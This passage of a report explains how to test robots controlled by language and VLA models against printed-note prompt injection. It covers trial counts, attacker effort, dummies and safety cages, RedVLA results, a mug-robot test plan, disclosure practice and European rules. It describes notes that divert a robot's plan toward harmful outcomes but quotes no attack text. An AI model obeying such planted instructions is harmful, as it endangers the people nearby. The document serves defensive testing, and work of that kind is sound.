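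| Malicious note | Harmless note | Trials per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 23 |
| 30% | 10% | 62 |
| 70% | 60% | 356 |
| 3% | 1% | About 770 |

*Physical AI* also gives 356 for the comparison between 60% and 70%. The last row could describe harmful contacts, which is why a laboratory can show in an afternoon that a note changes the robot's destination but may need weeks to show that the note makes the robot more dangerous.

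In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) found much the same with real robots. They had one policy clean up a spill with familiar objects and then with unfamiliar ones, which resembles an attack test because only the surroundings changed. The policy succeeded in 80% of trials with familiar objects and 28% with unfamiliar ones, and 7 to 14 trials per condition were enough to confirm a difference. In another task, the success rate was 68% when distracting objects were less common and 59% when they were more common. A hundred trials per condition were too few to tell whether that difference was real, and the researchers estimated that it would take about 500.

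A tester who doesn't know the size of the effect in advance might run 20 trials, look at the result and add more if it isn't yet significant. With an ordinary test, this raises the risk of a false alarm, because every look is another chance for noise to pass the threshold. In simulations by Snyder and colleagues, an ordinary test applied after each trial produced more false alarms than its stated limit allows.

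Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. One method, by Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, works like a series of bets against the claim that there is no difference. Applied to the kitchen, it starts with a stake of $X_0 = 1$ and updates it after each pair of trials:

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\big(1+\xi_n(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\big).$$

Here $r_1$ is 1 if the mug ends up in the sink with the malicious note and 0 if it doesn't, and $r_0$ is the same for the harmless note. The tester must choose the size of the bet, $\xi$, between 0 and 1 before seeing the pair's result. If the malicious note has no effect, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore stop and report an effect as soon as the stake reaches 20.

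With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, each pair in which only the malicious note sends the mug to the sink multiplies the stake by 1.5. The opposite result halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. After the 50 invented pairs, the stake would be $1.5^{14} \times 0.5^2$, or about 73, so the tester could have stopped by the fiftieth pair, and probably well before it.

On Toyota's data, the researchers' method would have saved roughly 45% of the real trials and 70% of the simulated ones. Much of the saving came from giving the robot partial credit for each completed step. With only success or failure recorded, the best sequential test would have saved about 25% of the real trials.

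An attack tester could also give partial credit for steps such as turning towards the sink, reaching it and letting go of the mug. But a higher average score doesn't prove that the mug ends up in the sink more often. A note that makes the robot hesitate near the sink could raise the score without ever achieving the attacker's goal. The method also relies on independent trials, so it doesn't solve the problem of repeated photographs.

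### How hard did the attacker try?

A researcher who tries many notes and reports the best one will usually overstate how well it works. Suppose 20 notes each have a true success rate of 10%, and the researcher tests each of them ten times. The best-scoring note will succeed about three times on average, for a reported rate of 30%. An unbiased estimate for that note requires new trials that exclude the ones used to select it.

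The number of notes also affects claims that a particular note works at all. If none of the 20 has any effect and the researcher tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The Bonferroni correction lowers the level to 0.25% per note, which keeps that chance at 5% or less. Toyota's study applied this correction across the policies it compared on each task, but not across tasks.

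Testing with a fixed, weak attacker causes the opposite error. The printed-note study used the same 20 notes throughout, and Samarakoon and colleagues leave optimised attacks, and whether their defences would hold against them, to future work. The average success rate across all 20 notes and three models was about 20%, but the most effective note averaged 80%. The 20% average applies to an attacker who picks a note at random, while 80% is closer to what an attacker with some practice could achieve. The stop-sign attacks on simulated cars worked only after a redesign, which also shows the risk of relying on weak attackers.

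Attack studies can avoid both errors by varying the attacker's effort and reporting three parts of it separately: what the attacker has access to, how many practice queries the attacker makes beforehand, and how many tries the attacker gets on the robot under test. Notes that the researcher abandoned along the way count as practice queries.

The success rate for any smaller number of tries can come from the same data. If a note succeeds in *c* of *n* tries in one scene, the estimated chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

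$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With two successes in ten tries, the chance of at least one success within three tries is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The tester calculates this for each scene and then averages over the scenes. The formula doesn't cover an attacker who watches the robot and improves the note after each failure. To measure that, the tester has to let someone attack this way and record which try first succeeds.

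The results could then appear in a table like this one, again with invented figures.

| The attacker's access and practice | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can leave a note, no practice | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Can leave a note, 1,000 practice queries to the same planner | 25% | 50% | 60% |
| Has the model's weights, unlimited practice | 40% | 70% | 80% |

The owner of an office kitchen who worries mainly about visitors should look at the top row, while a manufacturer that builds its robots around an open-weight model should look at the bottom row. Testing a defence requires another row for an attacker who knows how the defence works, as in the test of RoboGuard by Ravichandran and colleagues.

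## How can a dangerous outcome be tested on a real robot without hurting anyone?

Researchers may not deliberately produce the outcomes that matter most in a test of semantic attacks. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) conclude that it is neither ethical nor legal to systematically test situations in which a robot may harm people or damage infrastructure, or to deliberately run a robot at the edge of instability. They think simulators help only partly, because the worst accidents are rare and often come from perception, control and contact acting together, which current tools model poorly. They call for protocols that allow realistic attacks on physical robots while keeping the risk within a set limit.

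Only the last step of the test is off limits, when the arm or the hot coffee reaches a person. Leaving a note on a counter hurts nobody, and neither does letting the robot take an empty paper cup to the wrong place. A tester can therefore replace the person, the coffee or the last half-second of the test, and leave the robot otherwise unchanged.

### Substitutes for the person and the coffee

Each safety measure makes the test less realistic in a different way.

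| Measure | What it protects against | What it changes about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy with force sensors | Contact with a person | The dummy doesn't flinch or step aside, and the robot may not recognise it as a person |
| Harmless objects | Scalds, cuts and breakage | Weight, grip and appearance may differ |
| Reduced speed | Hard contact | The robot has the note in view for longer, and the liquid sloshes less |
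| Safety cage | Injury to anyone nearby | Nobody can walk in, call the robot back or take the note down |
| Independent emergency stop | Surprises | The operator may prevent the very outcome the test is meant to measure |
| Scoring the last safe moment | Outcomes too destructive even for a dummy | Some of the trials that count as dangerous would have ended harmlessly |

A dummy is only useful for testing collision avoidance if the robot's sensors respond to it as they would to a person. If they don't, the robot will hit the dummy when it would have stopped for a person, and will look more dangerous than it is. The tester can check this beforehand, with the robot's motors off, by having a person walk past the sensors and then moving the dummy past them. Mounting the dummy's arm on a motorised rail lets it reach for the mug. Li and colleagues suggest research on simulated or mixed-reality people.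 Software could draw a person who walks about freely into the robot's camera images, but LiDAR wouldn't detect her, so this method tests only camera-based safety functions.

Reduced speed is less necessary when the robot is in a cage with nobody inside, because it then mainly protects the equipment. The tester can start slowly but should work up to normal speed. The robot has less time to read the note at full speed, so the attack success rate measured at a quarter of that speed may not hold.

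The emergency stop needs its own circuit that cuts power to the motors, because a button that only sends a message to the robot's computer won't work if the computer has frozen or an attacker controls it. Stopping trials early also makes the rate of harmful contact uncertain. If 100 trials produce six harmful contacts with the dummy, and the operator stops another nine because they look dangerous, the rate without those stops would have been between 6% and 15%. The report should give that range, not just the 6%.

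The last safe moment is the point after which the robot could no longer stop in time. An arm moving at speed *v* needs a stopping distance of

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $t_r$ is the delay before it starts to brake and *a* is its deceleration. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second needs about 11 centimetres. The tester can draw an invisible line 11 centimetres from the dummy, stop the arm as soon as it crosses the line at that speed, and record the trial as one in which the arm could no longer have avoided contact by braking.

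An arm stopped at the line might have turned away before contact, so the tester should let a random half of the trials that cross the line continue. If 40 of 100 trials cross the line, and 14 of the 20 that continue end in contact, the estimated contact rate is 40% × 70%, or 28%. This requires a dummy that can withstand 20 blows, but it halves the wear on the equipment compared with letting all 40 continue.

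### What RedVLA tested on real arms

In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran physical tests of this kind with VLA models. They added a hazardous object to an ordinary scene, left the user's instruction unchanged, and checked whether the robot did something unsafe. The hazard contained no text, so this wasn't a semantic attack, but the same scoring method would work for one.

The researchers first tested six models in simulation, on tasks from LIBERO, a widely used benchmark for robot arms. With up to ten rounds of adjustment to each scene, the average rate of unsafe behaviour ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA to 95.5% for π0.5. When they ran π0.5 once in each scene adjusted for it, it behaved unsafely in 59.3% of cases, and within five runs in 87.7%. The 95.5% is therefore closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve, and the 59.3% to the risk from a single encounter.

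For the physical test, the researchers put π0 and π0.5 in control of Franka arms, a common research robot. The robots had to put a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl, and succeeded more than 90% of the time when there was no hazard. They then laid a knife on the object the robot was supposed to pick up, or stood cups in the arm's path. The robots grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task.

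A gripped knife and a toppled cup are good outcomes to count. Both are physical events that could easily lead to harm, and nobody has to stand near the robot to observe them. But the test doesn't show how dangerous the robot was, because that depends on where the arm moved the knife and how fast. The comparison scenes also had no extra object. Repeating the test with a spoon in place of the knife would show whether the robots failed to recognise a danger or would have grasped anything on top of the pear.

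Testing a robot that runs a less capable model may understate the danger, because in simulation the more capable models behaved unsafely more often. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, completed 97.1% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 76.5% for the original, but it behaved unsafely in 90.5% of cases, compared with 64.9%. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in the other two model families.

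They also trained a guard that monitors the VLA model's internal signals and halts the robot when it detects danger. In simulation, it cut the rate of unsafe behaviour from 90.9% to 31.4% on familiar tasks and from 98.3% to 46.7% on new ones. It also lowered ordinary task success by about 4 percentage points on familiar tasks and 10 on new ones. The defence in *EnvTrap* stopped far fewer accidents on real arms than in simulation, so this guard needs a physical test before anyone relies on these figures.

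### When should a test move to a real robot?

Liu and colleagues recommend testing at three levels. The first uses standard simulators for large, repeatable experiments. The second checks whether an attack still works through real sensors, for example with a printed note and a real camera. The third runs a real robot in closed loop, with safety cages, low speed and force, soft targets and independent emergency stops. Gong and colleagues propose four tiers: the model's text responses, its plans, simulation, and execution in the real world.

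The two proposals are easy to combine. Testing text responses and plans takes few resources, so it makes sense to start there, and the sensing level fills a gap between simulation and the real robot. But neither proposal specifies what result should allow a test to move up a level. That requires deciding both whether the attack is worth testing further and whether the next level is safe. The following criteria would be reasonable.

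| Next level | Evidence about the attack | Evidence about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | In new scenes, the malicious note changes the plan clearly more often than a harmless note | None needed |
| Real camera, no movement | The simulated robot reaches the attacker's goal clearly more often than with a harmless note | None needed |
| Real robot in a cage | The model's answer still changes when the robot's own camera sees the printed note from realistic positions | The worst commands the model could send cause no damage that the cage and dummy can't contain |

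An attack that fails at one level of testing may still work at the next, for instance because the simulated images were too small for the note to be legible. To catch some of these attacks, the tester can also try a random sample of the failures at the next level. Suppose five of 20 notes work in simulation, and the tester tries those five on the robot along with five of the other 15, chosen at random. If three of those 15 would work on the robot, the sample has about a 74% chance of including at least one of them.

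Testers should judge safety on the assumption that the attacker has complete control of the model. Before putting up the first note, they send the worst commands directly to the robot, such as driving at full speed towards the dummy or the edge of the cage. The list of 18 kinds of harm by Yeke and colleagues can help them choose which commands to try. If the cage, the speed limit and the emergency stop contain these movements, safety doesn't depend on what a note makes the model do.

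Even 60 successful tests of the emergency stop wouldn't prove that it is reliable enough to be the last safeguard. The tester needs a safety-rated device with a known failure rate, and the 60 tests only confirm that the device is connected properly.

### A test plan for the mug robot

This plan tests whether a printed note makes the kitchen robot take a mug to the sink instead of to the person who asked for it, and how often the detour would hurt a colleague at the sink. The numbers are suggestions, and the plan assumes the notes have passed the earlier levels.

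The attacker is a visitor who can leave one printed note on the counter and can't touch the robot or its software. Before the visit, the attacker may send up to 1,000 practice queries to the same planning model, using photographs of other kitchens. The attacker gets one try per errand and doesn't see the result. The test uses 12 malicious notes, and nobody may change them once the physical trials begin. Each malicious note has a harmless counterpart of the same size and typeface and about the same length.

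First, the tester has to confirm that the robot can do its job. In a pilot of 60 errands without a note, it should bring the mug to the requester at least 48 times, or 80%. If it doesn't, the tester can improve the robot or report the results only as evidence about its plans. The tester shouldn't drop the scenes in which the robot fails, because the result would then apply only to easy kitchens.

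Four mug positions, three note positions and two light levels make 24 scenes. In each scene, a dummy stands at the sink with a force sensor in its hand. The robot does three sets of four errands per scene: one without a note, one with a harmless note, one with a malicious note and one with a colleague's outdated reminder. The order within each set is random, and the tester erases the robot's memory after every errand.

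| Part of the test | Safety functions | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot without a note | All on | 60 |
| Main comparison, 72 errands in each of the four conditions | All on | 288 |
| Malicious and harmless notes, 36 errands each | Plan check off | 72 |
| Malicious and harmless notes, 36 errands each | Collision avoidance off | 72 |
| Trips to the sink at the user's request | All on | 120 |
| Second robot in the same kitchen, malicious and harmless notes, 72 errands each | All on | 144 |
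| First robot in a second kitchen, malicious and harmless notes, 72 errands each | All on | 144 |
| Total | | 900 |

The main comparison is large enough to detect an increase in diverted mugs from about 10% to 30%, if errands in the same scene aren't much alike, but it is too small to measure rare injuries.

In the 120 requested trips, the tester asks the robot to take the mug to the sink, so every trial includes the dangerous part of the journey. If no trip causes a harmful contact, the true rate is probably below 2.5% per trip. If the malicious note diverts 30% of errands, the rate per errand with the note is then probably below about 0.7%. On their own, the 72 errands with malicious notes could only show that this rate is below about 4%, even if none of them caused a harmful contact.

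This calculation treats the 30% as known and assumes that a diverted robot moves like one legitimately asked to go to the sink. A diverted robot might instead pause, turn round halfway or swing the mug. The tester can compare the paths and speeds of the 20 or so diverted errands with those of the requested trips. If they differ much, the shortcut doesn't work. Any harmful contacts on the way to the requester need a separate count.

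Turning off one safety function at a time shows what each contributes. With the plan check off, more mugs may reach the sink, and with collision avoidance off, more of the trips may end in contact. But the cage, the emergency stop and a speed limit that the model can't change must always stay in place. If that speed limit is stricter than the finished product's, the tester has to record each time it slows the robot, because the product wouldn't have slowed down then.

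Liu and colleagues recommend keeping logs at the level of the model, the plan, the action and the physical world. For the mug robot, the logs would contain:

- every image and text that the model received, whether the note was legible in the image, and the model's complete output
- the plan, the plan check's decision and the reason for it
- each skill the plan called, with its coordinates, and the movement commands that followed
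- the position and speed of every joint, and each time a safety function slowed or stopped the robot
- video from outside the robot, readings from the dummy and the final position of the mug

If a VLA model produces no plan that can be recorded, the tester can look for the moment when the arm's path departs from the paths it took without a note. All the devices also need to share the same clock. If the arm is moving at half a metre per second, a timing error of 100 milliseconds puts its recorded position off by five centimetres, enough for the tester to confuse a protective stop that came in time with one that came too late. Gong and colleagues point out that recording everything a robot perceives can threaten people's privacy, though this is hardly a concern in a closed cage.

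To measure the physical outcome, the tester records where the mug ended up, the smallest distance between the arm and the dummy, their relative speed at that moment, and the peak force and pressure of any contact. The mug contains cold, coloured water, which sloshes much like coffee. An absorbent pad covers the dummy's hand and forearm, and its weight gain shows how much liquid reached it. In a separate experiment without the robot, the tester can pour the same amount of hot water over a temperature sensor beneath artificial skin to estimate how bad the burn would have been.

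Each trial ends when the robot puts the mug down, when three minutes have passed, or when the operator presses the emergency stop. The operator should press it only for reasons listed in the plan, such as the robot leaving the marked area or picking up an object that isn't part of the test. The whole test stops if a person enters the cage while the robot has power, if a protection fails even once, or if the robot causes unexpected damage. After a repair or a change to the software, the tester reports the earlier and later trials separately.

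Harmful contact with the dummy is one of the outcomes the test is supposed to count, so it is no reason to end the test. Stopping at the first harmful contact would also make the contact rate hard to interpret.

The last two parts change the robot and the kitchen separately, so if the results change, the tester has some idea why. A second robot, with a different body but the same planning model, works in the first kitchen. The first robot then moves to a second kitchen, where different people run the trials.

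There are no people in the cage, so the plan can't test whether a bystander would notice that something was wrong. A separate study could test this safely by making the attacker's goal harmless. The robot would carry an empty paper cup at low speed, and the note would send it to the wrong desk. Volunteers would agree to work near a robot but would learn about the note only afterwards. An ethics committee would have to approve that small deception, but nobody would be in more danger than in an ordinary demonstration.

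### Who could run such a test?

At five minutes per trial, 900 trials take 75 hours of robot time. With one person running the robot and another scoring the results, that is 150 hours of work, plus the time to build the cage and analyse the data. A university group that already has suitable robots could do this. Renting or buying a second robot and travelling to a second kitchen would cost extra, though probably far less than a test car for research on automated driving.

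Access to the robot's software may be a bigger obstacle than money. An outsider can put up notes, film the robot, weigh the water and measure forces. But usually only the manufacturer can switch off the plan check or collision avoidance, and it has good reasons not to let others do so. Without the manufacturer's help, an outsider could run 756 of the 900 trials but might never find out why the robot stopped. Manufacturers could solve much of this by giving testers a read-only log from the safety controller (the separate computer that enforces speed limits and stops) and a test mode that works only inside a cage.

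A tester may need several companies to agree. Gong and colleagues list model providers, robot manufacturers, platform operators, system integrators and cloud services among those who share responsibility for such a robot. The company that hosts the model may have the only complete record of the model's inputs and outputs, while the manufacturer has the record of the robot's stops. Gong and colleagues also find that current robots often lack unified records of software updates and operation, so even willing companies may not have everything the tester needs.

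Manufacturers benefit from a low attack success rate, and researchers who have found a new attack benefit from a high one. An independent laboratory with no stake in the result could follow a fixed test plan and publish whatever it finds. Laboratories that certify industrial robots would be good candidates because they have experience measuring contact forces, though they would probably need outside help with the notes. Li and colleagues say the field still lacks certification procedures and shared test suites, and they expect rules to increasingly require attack tests before robots go into use.

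The companies should hear about a successful attack before the public does. In software security, researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A robot that follows written notes may be harder to fix in that time, because it still has to read labels, and any change to the model may affect its other tasks. If there is no fix by the deadline, the manufacturer can at least warn owners and offer a temporary restriction, such as a list of approved tasks.

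The researchers can publish the test design and the rates without publishing the notes. They can give the notes to the manufacturer and to laboratories that want to repeat the test. They can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the notes, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. If the notes become public later, readers can use the fingerprint to check that the text is the same as in the test.

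### Do current rules require a test against semantic attacks?

None of the main European robot standards and laws specifically requires testing against semantic attacks, but some impose broader duties that a manufacturer could hardly fulfil without considering such attacks.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as security affects the safety of industrial robots, according to a list of changes by ANSI, the American standards institute. The standard now requires a cybersecurity risk assessment, according to an expert's account in ELE Times. It refers to a technical specification, IEC TS 63074, which in turn relies on IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. The expert would have liked more emphasis on compliance with IEC 62443.

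These standards mainly suit threats such as an intruder on the network. A manufacturer could protect every connection and still sell a robot that follows instructions written on notes. The mug robot may not come under ISO 10218, because the scope statement in ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. A mug robot in a private home is clearly outside the standard, and one in an office kitchen is borderline.

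A Northern Ireland Assembly note confirms that the EU Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation requires manufacturers to protect machinery against corruption of its software and data, and control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could lead to a hazardous situation. A printed note that sends a robot carrying hot coffee towards someone fits that description fairly well, and after so many published attacks, a manufacturer would have trouble arguing that it was unforeseeable. But the regulation doesn't say how to test for such attacks.

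Some of these requirements may start later than the rest. In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry associations asked the European Commission to postpone the regulation's cybersecurity provisions until December 2027. That would match the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, which applies from 11 December 2027. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, noted that prEN 50742, a planned standard on protection against corruption, was running late. The regulation as a whole still starts in January, so manufacturers should check before counting on the extra months.

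The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI built into products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU. EUROGIP, a French organisation that deals with occupational risks, says both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation could apply to a machine with AI that affects safety, and gives the examples of an anti-collision device and a vision system that detects people. The mug robot's collision avoidance would fit these examples, but the planner that reads the note might not, because its job is to run errands. The law could then focus most on the parts of the robot that the note doesn't mislead.

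The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers must carry out risk assessments even before harmonised standards exist, and should take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability. Published attacks on robots are arguably part of that state. After an accident, a manufacturer that never tested how its robot responds to a written note may struggle to explain why, even though no rule required the test.

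### What should the report of a test state?

Whoever runs the test, readers need the following information to judge the result:

- what the attacker could access, how much practice the attacker had, and how many tries
- the robot, the exact model and its settings, the software versions and the dates of the trials
- the clean success rate, and any scenes or trials left out
- the number of notes, scenes, days and sites, as well as the number of trials
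- the results for malicious and harmless notes at each stage, from the plan to physical contact, with confidence intervals
- which safety functions were on, how often each one acted, and how often it stopped the robot unnecessarily
- every substitute for a real condition, including dummies, cold liquids, reduced speed and the cage
- the measured distances, speeds, forces and spills
- the number of trials that the operator stopped, and how the count treats them
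- who paid for the test, what access the manufacturer gave, and when it learned of the results
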